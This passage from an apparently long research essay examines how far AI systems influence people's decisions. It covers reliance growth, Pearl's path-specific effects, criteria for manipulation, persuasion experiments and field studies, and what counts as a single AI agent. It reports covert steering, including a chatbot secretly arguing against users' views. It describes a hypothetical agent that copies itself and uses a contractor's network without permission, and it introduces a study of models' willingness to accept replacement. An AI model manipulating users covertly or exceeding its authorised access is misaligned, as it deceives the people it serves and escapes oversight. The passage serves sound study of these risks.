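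A safety check on each message would miss the growth in ε, because no message has more influence than the current ε allows, however large ε has become. Oberman considers two other safeguards. A fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and resetting the relationship every fifteen rounds removes the incentive in this example. Neither reverses what has already happened. The reset in the model also returns ε to its starting value, whereas a person might still habitually rely on a chatbot after its memory is deleted.

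Like channel capacity, Oberman's measure of lost control concerns what could happen. If an adviser only recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, the adviser changes nothing. But the person can still guarantee less for themselves as ε rises, because they would follow the adviser just as often if it recommended something else.

The model covers only one person, whose goals stay fixed and whose skills do not decline from lack of practice. Applying it to a million readers requires an assumption about how their reliance changes. If everyone's reliance rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the advice in the mortgage example would change 150,000 decisions instead of 100,000, with no new users and no change in the advice.

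The model also leaves out anyone who uses advice to form a different plan. Oberman's driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and take a third road. A borrower who hears "fix your rate, because rates will rise" might decide to buy a cheaper house. Someone measuring ε would record a refusal, although the reply had changed what the borrower did. Oberman shows that a person who can use messages in this way never has less control than the model implies, and may have more, so the model can overstate the loss of control. A reach measure can instead understate influence, because ε misses these changed plans. Comparing people's actions with a baseline would include them.

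### Counting only the route through beliefs

A measure can also count part of an effect, such as the part that passes through a person's beliefs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to define such parts. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease as well. With x for taking the drug, x* for not taking it, Z for the amount of aspirin and Y for recovery, the two effects are

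natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

For the direct effect, patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, treats this distinction in terms of information theory, so the third view can use the distinction too.

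When a chatbot only talks, its whole effect passes through the reader, and the direct effect is zero. Separating direct from indirect effects is more useful when an assistant also takes actions. Suppose an assistant argues for a fixed rate and also preselects "fixed" on the application form. The table gives the share of readers who would take a fixed rate in each situation, again with made-up numbers.

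| | Nothing ticked | "Fixed" already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs as they would be without the argument | 50% | 55% |
| Beliefs as they are after the argument | 58% | 70% |

The total effect is 20 percentage points. The direct effect of the tick is 5 and the indirect effect through beliefs is 8. The other 7 appear only when the argument and the tick are combined. The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear systems, but they need not in other systems. An investigator could therefore credit the argument with 8 points, or with 15 by comparing the two rows when the box is already ticked.

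Experimenters could fill in this table by varying the argument and the tick separately. In general the split is harder to measure, because it depends on what the same person would have believed after a different reply, and researchers can't observe that once the person has read the first one. Pearl shows that researchers can still estimate the average under certain conditions. The main one is that, among people who match on everything the researchers measured, what someone would come to believe is unrelated to how they would act on a given belief. If cautious borrowers are both quicker to believe a warning and quicker to act on it, and nobody has measured caution, the estimate will be wrong.

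Pearl's path-specific effects extend the idea to any set of routes. The change travels only along the chosen routes, and everything else behaves as it would under the baseline. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use these effects to train agents that have nothing to gain from changing what they call delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where it is hard to define a good outcome and easy to do harm on purpose.

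In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Their method instead rewards the agent as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round.

They also simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. When the reward left out the route through users' preferences, those preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an agent's incentive to influence people therefore does not necessarily remove its influence, and a reach measure that left out this route would miss the remaining drift.

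Farquhar and colleagues designed a training method, so using it to measure reach extends their work. An investigator would have to choose a baseline for beliefs, which could be the beliefs people would have after talking to a trusted model, the way beliefs usually change over time, or the beliefs people held at the start. Experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, which is a serious problem for relationships that last months.

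If a chatbot only talks, leaving out the route through readers' beliefs gives an influence of zero, as in the first view, and including it gives the second view's total. The formulas make this choice explicit but don't justify it.

### Good reasons and manipulation

One possible reason is that manipulation seems different from persuading someone with good arguments. Suppose two models each change 100,000 mortgage decisions. One correctly points out that many borrowers could not afford their payments if rates rose. The other invents a forecast, because a lender pays the model's operator a commission on fixed-rate loans. The compliance rate, the average change and the number of bits can all be the same for both models, and both effects pass through beliefs. None of the quantities so far distinguishes the two models, so an investigator who wants to do so has to add a condition.

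*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four candidate criteria for manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Identifying such incentives helps predict where manipulation may arise, but a program that teaches mathematics has the same kind of incentive, and would be useless if it did not change what students believe.

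Requiring intent would exclude accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. There is no agreed test for this. They suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person, but a good teacher also adapts when an explanation fails.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. It is hard to decide what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Few users know how developers trained a model, and if that ignorance were enough,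 almost all chatbot advice would be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

When a commission is hidden, researchers could tell half the readers about it and see how much of the effect remained. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* takes a similar approach, testing whether an interface that discloses manipulation reduces the change in users' beliefs. The comparison is essential because good arguments also change beliefs. Even so, some readers might reject sound advice once they heard about a commission, and others might go on believing a false forecast.

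Harm is a poor way to identify manipulation. A borrower can lose money by following honest advice if rates unexpectedly fall, or happen to gain after believing a lie. Carroll and colleagues add that deciding which changes in people's beliefs are harmful will often be politically contentious. Checking whether a model's statements are true isn't enough either. In their example, someone who wants to stop another person from boarding a plane mentions real recent crashes.

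Users' approval is also an unreliable guide. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deferring to a model or changing one's behaviour as disempowering in itself. In feedback from Claude users, conversations with more potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Yet some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

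A more direct test would vary the justification given for the advice. If people follow the advice equally often when the justification is bad, the justification probably isn't persuading them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. However, the result may depend on the reader. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

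Researchers could use both experiments to estimate how many of the 100,000 changed decisions depend on sound reasons and would survive disclosure. They could report this number alongside the total, which would still be correct if the test for manipulation turned out to be wrong.

### How to find out whether reliance grows

Oberman does not estimate η or δ for real users, and existing studies have mixed results. In a month-long experiment, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that participants' agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while their independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Participants' reported willingness to take its advice rose slightly from day to day, whether or not the model had personal information about them.

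Other results suggest that reliance levels off quickly or does not grow. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People were less willing to ask the AI for advice than to ask friends and family, but the gap was smaller for those who used a flattering AI than for those who used a neutral one. This difference between the groups appeared early and then persisted. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that an earlier five-week experiment found no measurable increase in self-reported dependence.

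None of these results measures ε, which describes how far decisions depend on what the model recommends. Comparing light and heavy users would not be enough to measure it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who often use generative AI rely more on its advice once they have it, but they may also use it often because they already trust it.

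A better study would follow the same people for months, using one version of a model and decisions in which either option is reasonable, such as a choice between two savings accounts. Each month, chance would determine which option the model recommends. Then

ε = share choosing A when the model recommends A − share choosing A when it recommends B

In the mortgage example this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Such a study would need about 3,000 people for each recommendation at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.20 to 0.25, if the decisions are independent. Some participants should also stop using the model for several weeks, to show how fast reliance fades. Others should receive more flattering replies, to show whether the style of a message affects how fast reliance grows.

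A rise in ε could be sensible if people were learning that the model is usually right. To separate this from habit, researchers could occasionally give harmless but wrong advice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes such a test for employees who approve an AI agent's proposals. The testers insert proposals with serious errors, see whether the employees notice, and block the actions before they take effect. If people came to follow more of the good advice but no more of the bad, they would be learning when to trust the model. If they followed more of both, habit would be the more likely explanation.

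## How far people are moved, in experiments and in ordinary use

Estimating how many decisions a model has changed requires an estimate of its effect on each reader. Researchers have measured this effect most often for political opinions, usually by recruiting people online, having a chatbot argue with them for about ten minutes and then asking for their opinion again. These experiments find large effects, but a long field experiment in which politics came up only when users raised it found a very small one.

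### What a single conversation does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasive chat lasted nine minutes. The leading models of the time moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with the control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, or about 4 of the original 10 points.

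Supplying information increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Models told to supply information moved people by 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Giving the model details about the person it was talking to never added more than 1 point. In the market theory behind performative power, a firm has the most power when it can personalise, but on political issues the same arguments seem to work on many different people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

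These points measure average agreement and do not show how many people changed sides. To count changed decisions, researchers need a yes-or-no outcome.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August 2025, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion toward their side by 13.6 points. The comparison figure for an advertisement on that issue, 5.9 points, comes from an earlier experiment because a technical fault had left the new video blank.

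Four models took part in that experiment. A second experiment in November 2025 added three newer models but did not repeat the video, so only some of the seven were compared directly with an advertisement. The chatbots could also argue at greater length, writing a median of 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. Chen, Kalla and Le asked for opinions immediately afterwards, so their results do not show how long either effect lasted.

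Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to change. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarises a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris. After about six minutes, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects.

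### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with people who had strong reasons to win. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with a model or a human for a median of 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

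The models moved opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

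The debaters then practised against the model that had beaten them, but it still did better by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the model produced 294 almost instantly. The advantage therefore depends on readers being willing to read a lot of text.

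In the last experiment, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This is evidence that the effects extend beyond survey answers to behaviour, but we cannot work out from this ratio how many extra people donated per thousand conversations.

Ordinary advice about giving may have much less effect than a fundraiser's appeal. One likely reason is that a fundraiser tries to increase donations, while an adviser can recommend giving less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the groups. Ratings of how convincing a model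 is are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

### Eight weeks of ordinary conversations

Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

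Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. Among a million readers, those effects would amount to 10,000 and 210,000 changed answers.

The smaller total is imprecise. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 0.04 standard deviations between two of them. Adjusting for people's earlier views can remove much of this noise, but the true number could still be close to zero or a few tens of thousands.

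The 10,000 changes would also go in both directions, because the chatbot argued against each person's own view. In a population evenly divided over the policy, gross influence would be 10,000 and net influence close to zero. A sponsor who wanted the policy to pass would have to argue for it with everybody, including people who already agreed.

Secrecy probably does not explain why the hidden persuasion had so little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers warned some participants that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and the warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. A better explanation is that people rarely discuss an economic policy with a chatbot. If only one participant in twenty had discussed the policy at length and moved by 21 points, and the rest had not moved, the average would also be about 1 point. The average alone does not show whether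 a few people moved a lot or everyone moved slightly.

Repeated discussion of one subject does not necessarily change people's minds either. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed the same topic with a model once a week for four weeks, and their convictions remained fairly stable. People who trusted language models more, or who were more agreeable or extraverted, were more likely to report a change of opinion. However, the study had no control group that did not talk to a model, and participants judged for themselves how much they had changed.

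### Advice that people ask for

In a UK AI Security Institute trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports that 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being.

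The 75% includes people who would have done the same thing without the advice, so it is not the compliance rate ε. If a model's advice matches what people already favour in 90% of cases, 90% of them will appear to follow it even if they all ignore it. A figure of 75% is therefore compatible with strong influence or none. It also depends on people reporting their own behaviour accurately.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from an experiment with over 10,000 outpatient visits at a hospital in China. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before an appointment. The chatbot attached warnings to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time it mentioned them. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the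 caution about medicines to developers' concern about legal liability.

Among patients with access, the share who received a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower than the 87% among other patients of the same doctors. The share who had tests was 2.7 points higher, from a baseline of 23%. Yet only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the offer had no effect on those who ignored it, the effects on actual users were

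4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points fewer prescriptions

2.7 / 0.17 ≈ 16 points more tests

The first of these is larger than the effect of Kalla's openly persuasive conversation, although nobody had told this chatbot to persuade anyone. It applies to people who choose to use such a tool when offered one, and others might react differently. It also required a doctor's cooperation, since the changes occurred mainly among patients whose doctors said they were open to patients' views.

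In the months after the experiment, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have tests, though the evidence for this later effect is only suggestive. The effect on prescriptions faded. The experiment's great strength is that it used hospital records instead of relying on what patients remember or are willing to admit.

### Why exposure can matter more than persuasiveness

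The average effect in the hospital was small mainly because few patients used the chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science that fits this case, between receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they mainly measure whether people accept it.

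Political campaigns have to pay to reach voters as well as to persuade them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A conversation with a model is now very cheap, so most of that expense is probably for getting someone's attention.

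During the 2026 US midterm campaigns, some candidates used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that campaigns gave the models approved material and instructions, and that such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Few voters replied:

- In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.
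- A partner at a texting firm gave higher figures in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. About 5% to 10% of people replied, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.
- In a Wisconsin court election, a group texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is about 0.9%.

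Even when invited, people may rarely agree to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so.

The next table combines these rates with the effects from the experiments. The third row assumes that every voter who replies is as easy to persuade as the people in Kalla's openly persuasive conversation, an assumption that favors the campaign.

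| Situation | Share exposed | Effect on those exposed | Changes per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one openly persuasive conversation | 100% | 21 points | 210,000 |
| Everyone uses the stealthy chatbot for eight weeks | 100% | 1 point | 10,000 |
| A campaign texts everyone | 1.7% | 21 points | 3,600 |
| A hospital offers everyone a chatbot | 17% | 16 points (more tests) | 27,000 |

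The stealthy chatbot changes nearly three times as many answers as the campaign, although its effect on each person is 21 times smaller. Even if the campaign's model persuaded every voter who replied, it would change at most 17,000 minds per million texts. If its arguments stayed the same but a tenth of voters replied, it would change 21,000.

An assistant that people already use every day doesn't have this problem, since its users start the conversation. But it has less control over the subject, so even excellent arguments about the minimum wage may go unused if the user wants a recipe.

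### Missing effects in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that the experiments are a poor guide because real-world effects are hard to find. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that polls partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

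This election result is weak evidence about chatbots because most of the money went on advertisements, which cannot answer a voter's questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and there is no baseline to rule this out.

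Tadepalli's evidence on covert influence operations is stronger, because the operations' organisers had a strong incentive to use the most persuasive methods available. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. The report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker, but better writing would not have given these operations an audience.

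According to Tadepalli, experiments offer "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their time, read long messages and treat the model as a trustworthy source. They may also care less about the subject than people who would refuse to take part. This could inflate the effect per person. The comparison with debaters is less affected, because the human debaters had the same willing audience and still did worse than the model.

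Tadepalli deliberately limits the argument to direct political persuasion, mainly by campaigns and social media accounts that nobody asked to hear from. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by contrast, describes a voter who asked Claude how to vote to keep Spencer Pratt out of the top two in a mayoral primary. Claude recommended Karen Bass over Nithya Raman. Reply rates leave out conversations like this one. A single case can't show how common such conversations are, or how the voter would have voted without the answer.

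### Reasons the total could still be large

Kalla's result is reassuring, but it covers only one policy over eight weeks. A widely used assistant discusses thousands of subjects, and a slant in its training could affect many of them at once. If the effect were 1 percentage point on each of a hundred questions, the average user would change one answer. Nobody has tested whether an effect would recur across subjects like this. Even on one question, a 1-point effect across ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would change 12 million people's answers.

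Small effects could also accumulate over time, depending on how quickly they fade. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion produced an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If nothing faded, a year at the same rate would produce about 0.22, more than half the effect of the open conversation. If only 40% of any change survived each month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the effect would level off at about 0.04. These calculations are rough, since the effect may fade quickly at first and then stop fading, but they show that measuring persistence is as important as measuring the initial effect.

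People also hear other arguments between conversations with a model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. When the model had raised their belief in the theory, a later correction reversed the increase. A model's slant may therefore have little lasting effect if friends and newspapers often contradict it, though a slant that nobody notices would be corrected less often.

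Growing reliance could make later advice more effective, even if the early advice had little effect. Studies of whether reliance grows have had mixed results, but they suggest some ways it might. Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close people felt the AI to be. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that people became more inclined to seek advice from the flattering model mainly because they felt understood, not because they became more certain of their views. Neither result shows that people made different decisions.

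An influence of this size would probably not be detectable in election results. If a tenth of voters used an assistant that moved their votes by one percentage point, the overall vote share would move by 0.1 points, far less than the four-point error in the 2026 polls. If the influence had begun months earlier, the polls would already include it. A shift of 0.1 points can still decide a very close race, so failing to find an effect in the national result doesn't rule out one that matters.

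Huxiu's commentary notes that every new communication technology has prompted similar fears and that people have often overestimated the effects, which is a good reason not to assume the worst. But it also warns that if one assistant became the main way people search, shop and get political information, even small effects per conversation would give its owner a great deal of power.

### Field data that would settle the size

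The most useful evidence would come from randomising answers, as in a study of reliance, but in an assistant people already use. A developer could give consenting users one of two versions that answer a few questions differently. Researchers would compare the two groups' opinions and decisions, including on subjects the users never raised. Some users would also need to go without the assistant for a while, because comparing the two versions would not reveal the effect of a slant they share.

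Three further measurements would make the result usable in a total:

1. Conversation logs should show what share of users discussed each subject, and for how long. Researchers could then tell a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few, as in the hospital experiment.
2. Outcomes should include records of behaviour, such as purchases, medical tests or whether someone voted, along with survey answers.
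3. Follow-up should continue for at least a year, including several months after the two versions become identical again, to show how quickly the effect fades.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Without random assignment, researchers could easily have blamed the chatbot for this difference. The paper also recommends checking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered alternatives and could refuse it, because recording only whether they accepted it would not show this.

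Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51%, or fewer if they could adjust for people's earlier opinions. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a point would take about 4 million people in each group, and only the companies behind the largest assistants could provide that many.

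## Which thing acts: a reply, a conversation or a model

An assistant that changes one answer in a hundred has a large total effect because it holds so many conversations. Calling that total one agent's reach assumes that a single agent holds them all. There are at least six candidates for the agent:

- a single reply
- a conversation, meaning all the messages in one exchange with a user
- a running instance, meaning the model at work on particular hardware
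- the weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that every copy of the model shares
- a deployed product, meaning the weights together with instructions, memory and tools
- the developer with all its models

Suppose the million readers in the mortgage example all use the same model weights, 700,000 through the developer's own app and 300,000 through a bank's service. Each server handles 1,000 of the conversations. The developer also runs a smaller model, which recommends a fixed rate to another 500,000 people. As before, the advice has a 0.1 probability of changing a given reader's decision, whichever model gives it.

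| Candidate for the agent | Readers | Expected number of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| One reply or one conversation | 1 | 0.1 |
| One server | 1,000 | 100 |
| The developer's app | 700,000 | 70,000 |
| The weights | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| The developer with both models | 1,500,000 | 150,000 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The effect on borrowers is the same whether we count each conversation or the model's weights as the agent. A million agents that each change 0.1 decisions produce the same mortgages as one agent that changes 100,000, but only the single agent has a wide reach.

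### What a user talks to

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing we talk to is something close to a conversation. He calls such things quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have genuine minds. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his five requirements for the thing we talk to. It should process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have apparent beliefs and desires that are coherent, really have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and form a single unified system.

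Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one message in a conversation may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

That leaves a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers' comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on hardware around the world. Because some services switch models partway through a conversation, Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before.

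On this account, the mortgage example contains a million quasi-agents with one reader each. But Chalmers is asking what a user talks to, and something else could be the source of an effect on many people. A tax code stays the same while people fill in their returns and has very different results for different people, yet it affects all of them. So his second and third reasons don't count against treating the weights as the source of the influence. His first reason is also weak once the weights are running on real machines.

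Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers leaves out phenomenology, or what it is like, if anything, to be an LLM interlocutor. The complaint matters more for AI welfare than for AI influence, which doesn't require consciousness.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation involves a lasting individual, because he thinks little connects one step of the computation with the next apart from the transcript and the similar weights. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes his suggestion that ten underlying systems might produce a user's AI "friend" while also producing millions of other characters for other people.

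### Personas that recur across conversations

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by pointing to the model's internal processing. For each token (a word or fragment) it processes, a language model stores intermediate results and uses them later. By their count, Llama 3 70B, an open model, uses 64,000 links to earlier text when it predicts what follows the first hundred tokens. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, a representation of the second line's final word can appear before that line begins and then guide the whole line. If the service switched models halfway through the line, the new model would process the existing text without access to the plan, and might produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore treat a change of model as the start of a new candidate mind, and prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers' thread.

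They then add two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters with recognisable beliefs, values and traits. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Pushing the activity along one of them changes the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited only the stored traces of that persona, not the transcript. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always answered "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always answered "language model".

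A candidate mind on the instance-persona view is a stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active, while on the model-persona view it is the set of mechanisms that produce the persona wherever the model runs. If the same helpful assistant answered all the borrowers, there would be a million minds on the first view and one on the second. If training left a model with a single persona, the model-persona view would imply one mind per model, which is the candidate that Chalmers rejected.

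The model-persona view offers the best philosophical case for treating the weights as one agent, but Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have proved it. No memories or new beliefs pass between the conversations, so if one borrower credibly reports that the central bank has raised rates and another that it has cut them, the single mind would believe both. The view also requires personas to have real boundaries, and the evidence for these is preliminary. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that being able to control a trait such as flattery doesn't show where one AI mind ends, just as a drug that makes people talkative doesn't turn everyone who takes it into one person.

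A product's persona is also distinct from the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates "Paul", an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 that lost its persona but kept the memory of having been Paul. One model can appear under many names. Claude's Constitution lets a business present Claude as "Aria from TechCorp", but doesn't let the business instruct it to abandon its principles. A borrower who checks advice from the developer's assistant with the bank's assistant may therefore be consulting the same model twice.

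### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers need to identify AI agents to decide whom to hold liable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT service and sends out several small Qwen models. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. It is unclear which AI did this, or how many AIs there were.

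Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects each action to a human or company that can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. They count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires that together cause actions.

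Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is equally happy when either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. Only punishing both will then deter them, so for legal purposes they are one agent.

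By this standard, sharing weights is not enough to make two conversations one agent. The Constitution describes a case where Claude negotiates for one person against another instance of Claude that represents someone else. The two instances share weights but pursue different outcomes. Sharing weights isn't necessary either, since models from three companies could pursue one goal together.

Many goals are also what philosophers call indexical, meaning they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. A climber who wants to reach a summit is not satisfied when a friend reaches it instead. If each mortgage conversation aims only to help its own borrower, a million conversations have a million different goals, even if those goals sound alike.

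Thin identity is much easier to establish for chatbots and is enough for many uses of a reach measure. A regulator can attribute the million conversations to the developer, and the bank's instructions to the bank, without deciding how many minds were involved. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity won't be enough to govern AI agents, because they make decisions that no human chose or could practically monitor. Their argument is stronger for a program that manages a business for a year than for one that answers a question about mortgages.

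They don't claim to have a general method for finding the bundles. Agents can copy themselves, disappear within minutes, or have their parts replaced one by one, and similar behaviour can come from different goals. They propose to solve this with a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, since sharing it with any others would put the company's money and computing power at risk. Even if this prediction is right, it would not help anyone count chatbots that own nothing.

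### Models taught what "I" means

One could also ask the model what it is. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, show why its answer is poor evidence and why it may still matter. They trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of the self: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal and the preferences. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

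Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical choices. The table shows the average percentage of responses across the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves making a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
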